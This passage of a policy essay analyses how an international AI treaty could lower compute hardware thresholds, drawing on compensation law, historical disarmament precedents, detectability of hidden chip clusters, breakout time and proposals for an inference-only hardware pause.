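Several conditions would reduce the danger. The exemption could cover only hardware its owner had registered well before anyone proposed the cut. It could also expire after a fixed time, and bar owners from adding chips or from selling them to anyone but a declared facility. The United States took a similar approach with machine guns in 1986, when Congress banned civilians from acquiring new ones but let them keep and trade those already on a federal register.

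Governments could instead buy the chips. One H100-equivalent cost about $11,000 at the average performance per dollar of late 2025, while an H100 itself cost about $31,000 in a typical 2025 purchase. Buying the 200,000 H100-equivalents in the example above would cost roughly $2 billion to $6 billion. Governments would save money by waiting for chips to become cheaper, but the risk would grow in the meantime.

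Scher and colleagues also suggest paying a reduced price for broken chips, so that nobody repairs them and uses them outside the treaty. They rate compensation and storage programmes as very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents within a country, where satellite images and electricity records no longer help.

Paying owners for their hardware would not always restore their access to computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a survey in which 85 per cent of academic AI researchers had no budget for cloud computing. A university that received a single payment for its server might spend it on something else, leaving its researchers with no money to rent computing time. Vouchers for computing time would protect them better than cash.

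With remote access, the chips move to a monitored site and their owners keep using them over the internet. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* call this "not overly onerous" because cloud customers already work this way. That is fair for most university researchers, who already share central clusters they rarely see. Remote access suits a clinic less well if the law or its patients require data to stay on the premises. Kitaeff and colleagues list control over where data is kept among the reasons Australian institutions run their own machines. A machine that controls laboratory equipment may also need to be beside it.

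Announcing a lower threshold long in advance has the same advantages and risks as publishing a schedule. A treaty could reduce the risk of last-minute sales by barring changes in ownership of the affected hardware as soon as the parties announce the lower threshold, and requiring owners to move the hardware only later.

### Registering chips before the treaty covers them

A registration threshold well below the coverage threshold would give officials a list before each cut. Owners between the two would report what they had and when they sold it, but could keep their machines at home without inspections. To stay n years ahead of the cuts, the lower threshold has to be:

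registration threshold = coverage threshold / g^n

Authorities may need two years to find clusters just above 16 H100-equivalents, so owners should have to register clusters at least two years before the treaty covers them. If training efficiency triples each year, the registration threshold should be 1.8 H100-equivalents while the coverage threshold is 16. A registration threshold of 1 would give about two and a half years' notice and would match the size at which the draft already asks governments to monitor sales.

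Registration at that size would include some workstations. Owners might also see registration as the first step toward losing their hardware, and they would often be right. Governments could encourage owners to register by paying compensation only for registered chips, so that those who expected the threshold to fall would gain by registering early.

### How long do chips last?

The parties could also leave old clusters alone and wait for them to wear out. Kitaeff and colleagues found that two Australian universities were still using Nvidia's P100, a chip from 2016, in October 2024. Some chips therefore remain useful for about eight years. The study does not record how many P100s had failed or been thrown away, so it does not establish how long chips usually last.

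Commercial owners may replace chips sooner. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 chips during 2023, when it was switching to H100s, but would retire none in 2026, because customers still wanted older chips. In both cases the decision depended on demand. A working chip that one company discards can also be useful to another. A treaty that made new chips harder to get would give people a reason to keep old ones longer.

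If training efficiency tripled every year, it would grow about 6,600-fold over eight years, and waiting would not work. If the treaty's research restrictions held the gain to 1.1x a year, efficiency would only about double in that time, and the parties could probably wait. Grandfathering also depends on slow efficiency gains. Neither waiting nor grandfathering would help much if the parties were lowering the threshold in response to a sudden breakthrough.

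### What US law requires

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use this power to centralise its chips. A treaty would not remove the duty to pay, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights.

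The law is clearest if officials seize the chips. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to keep prices up. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, and that the government must pay for movable goods as it must for land. Compensation normally equals market value and does not usually cover lost business or a delayed research project.

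It is less certain whether a government would owe compensation for banning possession. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a brewer whose brewery had lost most of its value when Kansas banned alcohol. Governments have relied on that reasoning ever since to outlaw harmful goods without paying for them. An American government could make the same argument for banning unmonitored clusters, though the argument would be harder to make if the chips remained legal in a declared facility.

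Compulsory relocation falls between seizure and ordinary regulation. The owner would keep title to the chips and could still use them, much as someone required to store explosives in a licensed building still owns them. But inspectors would control physical access, and in *Horne* the Court found a taking even though the growers kept a share in the proceeds. If a court treated relocation as regulation, it would apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

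A published schedule would weaken many owners' claims under that test. Someone who bought 16 H100s a year before a scheduled cut in the threshold to 8 could not reasonably have expected to keep them, unlike someone who bought them before the treaty.

Monitoring would usually cost less. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court found that even a small cable television box permanently attached to a landlord's building was a taking. Cameras and network limiters that inspectors installed in an owner's server room might also count as a taking, but the compensation could be tiny. After *Loretto*, New York set it at one dollar for most landlords. Inspectors' visits are easier to defend. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the court struck down a California rule that gave union organisers access to farms without compensating the owners, but said that governments may generally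 require safety inspections as a condition of a licence.

Compensation law would make lowering the threshold more expensive but wouldn't prevent it. The greater legal danger is that the body lowering the threshold has no authority to bind Americans. In 2006, a federal appeals court held in *NRDC v. EPA* that a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties was not enforceable as American law. To avoid this problem, Congress would have to pass a law requiring an agency to apply each new threshold and clearly defining the limits of the agency's authority.

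### Bump stocks

A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The US firearms agency, the ATF, had repeatedly told manufacturers that such devices were legal. After a gunman used them to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in October 2017, the agency reinterpreted the law. Its December 2018 rule classified bump stocks as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, without compensation.

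The ATF estimated that Americans had between 280,000 and 520,000 bump stocks. Owners reportedly handed in fewer than a thousand before and shortly after the deadline, although one retailer surrendered about 60,000. The compliance rate is unknown because owners could also destroy the devices at home and nobody had a register of them. Washington State offered $150 for each device in early 2019 and reached its limit of about 1,000. That suggests payment helped, though the buyback was small and the ban was about to take effect.

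In June 2024, the Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three in *Garland v. Cargill*. It held that a rifle with a bump stock did not meet Congress's definition of a machine gun, so the agency had gone beyond the law. Owners who had obeyed the rule by destroying their devices ended up worse off than those who had ignored it. If a court struck down a lower threshold under an AI treaty in a similar way, the next cut would be much harder to enforce, because owners would expect to benefit from waiting.

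The case also shows the weakness of relying on harmful-goods law to avoid compensating owners. In 2021, a federal appeals court rejected a compensation claim, reasoning that the owners had never had a right to possess machine guns. The 2024 decision undercut that reasoning.

### Australia's gun purchase

Australia paid gun owners when it banned weapons they already had. In April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, the national and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, along with pump-action shotguns. Owners had about a year, until the end of September 1997, to sell these guns to the government. The national government raised the money by temporarily increasing an income tax levy. The constitution required it to provide fair terms for property it acquired.

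Owners gave up about 640,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of all the guns in Australia, and received more than A$300 million, or roughly A$500 per gun. The share of banned guns that owners surrendered is uncertain because New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania had not required people to register ordinary rifles and shotguns. The new agreement required registration in every state.

Australia's gun buyback combined clear legislation, fair prices and enough time, and the public supported it after a massacre. A cut to a hardware threshold might have less public support, because it might follow only a technical report on training efficiency. Australia also made one large change, and owners might have cooperated less if the government had come back every year for another class of guns.

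### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is closer to an AI treaty in one respect, because rival governments agreed to give up expensive equipment they already owned. It limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. When the conference opened, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the three largest navies scrap 66 ships, some still under construction, totaling almost 1.9 million tons.

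The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed the ships to be scrapped by name. The parties had six months from its entry into force to make most of them unfit for combat and 18 months to finish scrapping them. They largely complied. The US Navy, for example, sank the *Washington*, a battleship about three-quarters complete, in a weapons test in 1924. Compliance was helped by the fact that battleships were few, famous and hard to hide, and belonged to the governments that had signed the treaty. Servers in private laboratories are numerous, little known and easier to hide, and they don't belong to the governments that would sign an AI treaty.

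Even so, Japan refused to scrap the battleship *Mutsu*, which it had just completed. The other powers let Japan keep it, and in return the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. If an AI treaty exempted a favoured American laboratory, China would probably ask for something similar.

The parties cut their fleets again in 1930, but by much less. The London Naval Treaty required Britain, the United States and Japan to remove a total of nine more capital ships from combat service, and it let each country keep one for training. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. The navies made two cuts in eight years, whereas a hardware threshold might have to fall several times in that period.

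### Should old hardware be exempt?

The case for covering old hardware is that a chip's age makes no difference to what it can train. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so adding newer monitored ones does not make the old ones safer. If a single illegal model could cause a catastrophe, a permanent exemption for thousands of clusters is hard to justify. An exemption would also favour countries whose citizens had bought the most hardware before the threshold was lowered, and other countries might refuse to lower it on those terms.

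The case against strict coverage is mostly practical. The owners newly covered by a lower threshold are the ones governments are least able to find without their help. If officials seize one group's machines without paying, the next group will have less reason to register. The lower threshold might then leave inspectors knowing less about where the chips are. Strict coverage is also unfair to people who followed the rules, most of whom would never have tried to train a dangerous model.

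MIRI's estimate of the danger supports eventually covering old clusters, but not taking them without payment. Governments that considered even a small chance of extinction unacceptable would find several billion dollars in compensation a minor expense. Anyone who thinks the danger is much lower has a better argument for exempting old clusters, but would probably also question the need for such a low threshold.

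A treaty could require owners to register old hardware immediately and start monitoring it later. In the opening example, the department would have registered its two servers when the threshold was still 16. After the cut to 8, it would normally have 120 days either to sell them at a fair price or to have them moved at public expense and keep using them remotely. If the cut followed a breakthrough, it would have to switch them off at once and would receive rent until they were moved. The neighbouring department, with its single server, would already be on the register when the next cut came.

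## How low can the threshold go before it cannot be enforced?

A lower threshold means inspectors must look for more and smaller sites, which are harder to find. Suppose a million H100s belong to owners no government knows about. Those chips could form about 59,000 clusters of 17, each just above a threshold of 16. If the threshold were 4, they could form 200,000 clusters of five. Below some threshold, inspectors would miss so many clusters that lowering it further would restrict only honest owners.

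MIRI's researchers think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They set the threshold in their draft at 16 chips partly because anything lower would be even harder, and they admit that even 16 will probably be challenging.

### What gives a cluster away

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) looked for the size at which each way of finding a hidden data centre stops working. The table combines their descriptions with training times calculated from the MIRI draft's assumptions. The last column assumes a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025.

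| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 160 years |
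| 16 | 16 kW | None | 2 years | 1,000 years |

Cooling equipment is the best clue to a data centre when viewed from above. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100s rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

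Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Inspectors would also have to tell a 100-kilowatt cluster from cold stores, telephone exchanges and other businesses that use power day and night. An owner with a private generator would not appear in the records.

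Chips also become more energy-efficient each year, by 29 to 40 per cent according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that held 10,000 H100s in 2022 could hold enough 2026 chips to match about 28,000 to 38,000 H100s. Satellites that can find only sites above 10 megawatts would therefore miss more computing power every year.

Sales records could help enforce a lower threshold, because they identify buyers whatever their buildings look like. Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Berkeley statistician William Fithian points out that a business spending $10 million on computers will report it to the tax authorities to claim the deduction. But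 that sum bought about 900 H100-equivalents in late 2025. The purchase of a single server is much harder to trace, and smuggled chips may leave no record.

These methods also differ in who can use them. A government can search its own territory with sales records, tax returns, electricity bills and the police. A rival government can use satellites without permission, but it needs cooperation to see utility records or fly drones over a suspected site. China might enforce a threshold of 16 at home and still be unable to convince the United States that it had. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states may also keep AI chips at military sites that they refuse to open.

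### Does every policy have a breaking point?

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory grouped the policies in eight proposals by task: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and preventing misuse of monitored chips. For each task, they asked whether it has an "enforcement breaking point", a size below which the policies no longer work.

The paper finds a lower limit only for locating existing chips. If nobody is trying to hide, inspectors can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but their chances drop sharply below that. If owners are hiding their chips, inspectors cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Tracking new chips gets harder as the threshold falls, because a thief needs to steal fewer of them to reach it, but the paper identifies no size at which tracking fails. Inspectors can prevent misuse of monitored chips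 at any size, since they can switch off a whole facility if they have doubts.

The paper's result for new chips depends on excluding consumer hardware, which is a large omission at a threshold of one H100-equivalent. Five RTX 5090 gaming cards together exceed one H100 in 16-bit speed, and nobody tracks gaming cards from the factory to a monitored building. The paper also leaves out legal obstacles and how the United States and China would verify each other's compliance.

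Two proposals set their hardware thresholds where detection is easier. *A Narrow Path* would require licences from 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100-equivalents, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* from 10^18, or about 1,000. They can do this because they would ban only training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit of 10^24. Someone who thinks a run of 10^24 FLOP is already dangerous needs a hardware threshold low enough to prevent it, even if that threshold is harder to enforce.

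### Breakout time

A threshold can work even if inspectors need months to find a violator, provided the violator needs longer to reach its goal. Arms-control specialists call the time a violator needs "breakout time". The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb, to give other governments time to respond.

For a hardware threshold, breakout time is how long the largest unmonitored cluster would take to train a dangerous model. At a fixed threshold, it shrinks as training becomes more efficient:

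breakout time after t years = breakout time at the start / g^t

As before, g is the yearly gain in training efficiency. If 10^24 FLOP is the danger point, 16 H100s start with a breakout time of two years. Suppose inspectors need six months to find a secret cluster and stop it. The last column shows how long the original threshold would keep giving them that much time.

| Yearly gain | Breakout time after one year | Breakout time after two years | Time until it falls below six months |
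|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 22 months | 20 months | 14.5 years |
| 1.5x | 16 months | 11 months | 3.4 years |
| 3x | 8 months | 81 days | 15 months |
| 10x | 73 days | 7 days | 7 months |

Lowering the threshold would restore the breakout time, but smaller clusters also take longer to find. Halving the threshold might increase the time inspectors need from six months to a year, which would cancel the benefit of the longer breakout time.

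Inspectors can deter cheating without being certain of catching everyone. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a rule from computer security, that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If inspectors had a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a given secret cluster, they would catch 92 per cent of two-year training runs. If training became three times as efficient each year, the same run would take eight months after one year, and inspectors would catch 57 per cent. After two years, they would catch only 25 per cent. Those odds might still deter a company, but they might not deter a government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage.

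The hardware threshold does not stop a government from breaking the treaty openly. Such a government could expel the inspectors and train AI on the chips in its declared facilities. With 100,000 H100s, it would match the largest training runs of 2025 in two months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips may make such a breakout too quick. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI models, and relies on other governments to act quickly against a breakout.

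### Limits on production

Once the threshold can go no lower, a treaty could try to stop unmonitored clusters from growing. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Inspectors could track every new chip from a few factories to a monitored facility, or the parties could halt production. If this worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

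In November 2026, a new rule tightened US controls on chip production by barring chip makers from relying on customers' statements about how powerful their designs are. The rule covers production methods that are about ten years old. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes a pause that also threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. A treaty that extended production controls to less powerful chips could disrupt ordinary electronics in the same way.

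Production controls also depend on the industry staying concentrated. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese AI companies to rely more on domestic chips as American restrictions tighten. Each factory that can make good AI chips without foreign suppliers would be another site for inspectors to watch. Fithian says China has not come close to making everything it needs, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory would be easier to find than the clusters it supplied. This chokepoint should therefore last for some years, but export controls may be weakening it.

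Limits on production do not reach chips that are already hidden, and better training methods will make those more dangerous until they wear out.

### Controls built into chips

Chips could also enforce some rules themselves. A chip might stop working unless it regularly received a new digital licence, or it might limit how fast it exchanged data with other chips, which would make large training runs impractical. Cluster size would then matter less, because each chip would be restricted wherever it was used.

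MIRI expects on-chip controls that could withstand a hostile government to need another two to five years of development. It thinks engineers could add them to existing chips in one to two years, but only if officials already knew where the chips were, because an owner evading the rules could otherwise decline to install the new software. These controls would therefore help mainly with future chips and with owners who had already come forward.

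### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed enforcing a pause in training through hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which would run finished models but restrict the extra operations that training requires. In one version, the manufacturer would permanently build an approved model's internal numbers into the circuits.

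Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that chips built for a single model already exist. Few buyers want them because a better model soon comes out, but a pause would remove that drawback. As production of these single-model chips grew, governments would retire the old chips, so people could keep using AI while the capacity to train new models shrank.

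The proposal would still require governments to find hidden chips. In the English version of the article, published in Mint, the three concede that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips. But governments would have to conduct only one thorough search, whereas a falling threshold would require a new and harder one after every cut.

Until the old chips were gone, inspectors would also need to confirm that they were only running models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three measures, any one of which would make its author confident that such checks could substantially slow training:

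- proof that accounts for more than 95 per cent of a chip's computation or memory
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
- repeating the chips' calculations closely enough to leave less than 0.01 per cent of their output available for hidden messages

The author knew of no demonstration that had reached any of these levels. Fithian also says the tools will take some time to become reliable. The pause would therefore be weakest in its first years, when nearly all the world's chips could still train models.

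### Could the pause last ten years?

Eichengreen and his co-authors write that a pause could continue for "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Figures from the Nautilus interview allow a rough test. Fithian says OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in late 2026, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Suppose that a significantly better model would take ten times as much computation. At the start of the pause, an evader would need about 417,000 such chips for a year, which is close to the article's own estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. After t years, the number needed would be:

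chips for a one-year run = 417,000 / g^t

| Yearly gain | Chips needed after ten years | Years until 10,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 161,000 | 39 |
| 1.5x | 7,200 | 9.2 |
| 2.1x | 250 | 5.0 |
| 3x | 7 | 3.4 |
| 10x | Fewer than 1 | 1.6 |

If inspectors can reliably find only sites with 10,000 chips or more, the pause lasts ten years only if efficiency grows by no more than about 45 per cent a year. A census that ruled out hidden clusters of 1,000 chips would raise that limit to 83 per cent, and one that ruled out clusters of 100 would raise it to 130 per cent. Most estimates of efficiency growth in recent years are higher than that.

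The calculation is probably too pessimistic at high rates of progress, where an evader would need more chips than the formula gives, because seven would not have enough memory to train a model like Astra. It may be too optimistic about the computation required, because an evader might need less than ten times Astra's computation to build something dangerous.

The claim of a decade is therefore plausible only if the pause also slows research, which it might do by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author of the proposal, argues that AI systems could not improve themselves by training successors on inference-only chips. But a model running on those chips could still look for better training methods, and an evader could use those methods on hidden older chips. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress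 in this way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that inspectors who monitor declared chips cannot rule out such work in secret data centres.

### A short-lived tool?

Critics can argue from all of this that hardware thresholds will soon be obsolete. Barnett favours a treaty with such thresholds but accepts much of the argument. He writes that if efficiency gains continue unchecked, governing AI through computing power will probably become infeasible, for example once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks lost ground in training methods is almost impossible to recover, because nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm.

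Someone who expects the threshold to become unenforceable soon might prefer to monitor people and companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors inside AI companies could audit the jobs that use the most computation and limit how long AI agents work unsupervised. These checks would not weaken as training became cheaper, but they would miss any group that inspectors didn't know about, such as one with 16 H100s. They would therefore work better alongside a hardware threshold than as a replacement for it.

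Supporters reply that a threshold only has to last until something better is ready. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that AI can be stopped but governments need to target the chips. A treaty that held for a few years would give engineers time to finish on-chip controls and factories time to switch to inference-only chips. Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, although they want one that could last for decades.

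Whether a threshold lasts long enough depends mostly on how much the research restrictions slow efficiency gains. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents will stop giving inspectors the six months they need after only 15 months, while on-chip controls are likely to take two to five years. If efficiency grows 1.5x a year, the threshold would hold for more than three years, which might be just long enough for those controls to arrive. Governments would do better to start production controls and a chip census immediately than to wait until the threshold reaches its lower bound, because every untracked chip sold in the meantime would add to the hidden stock.
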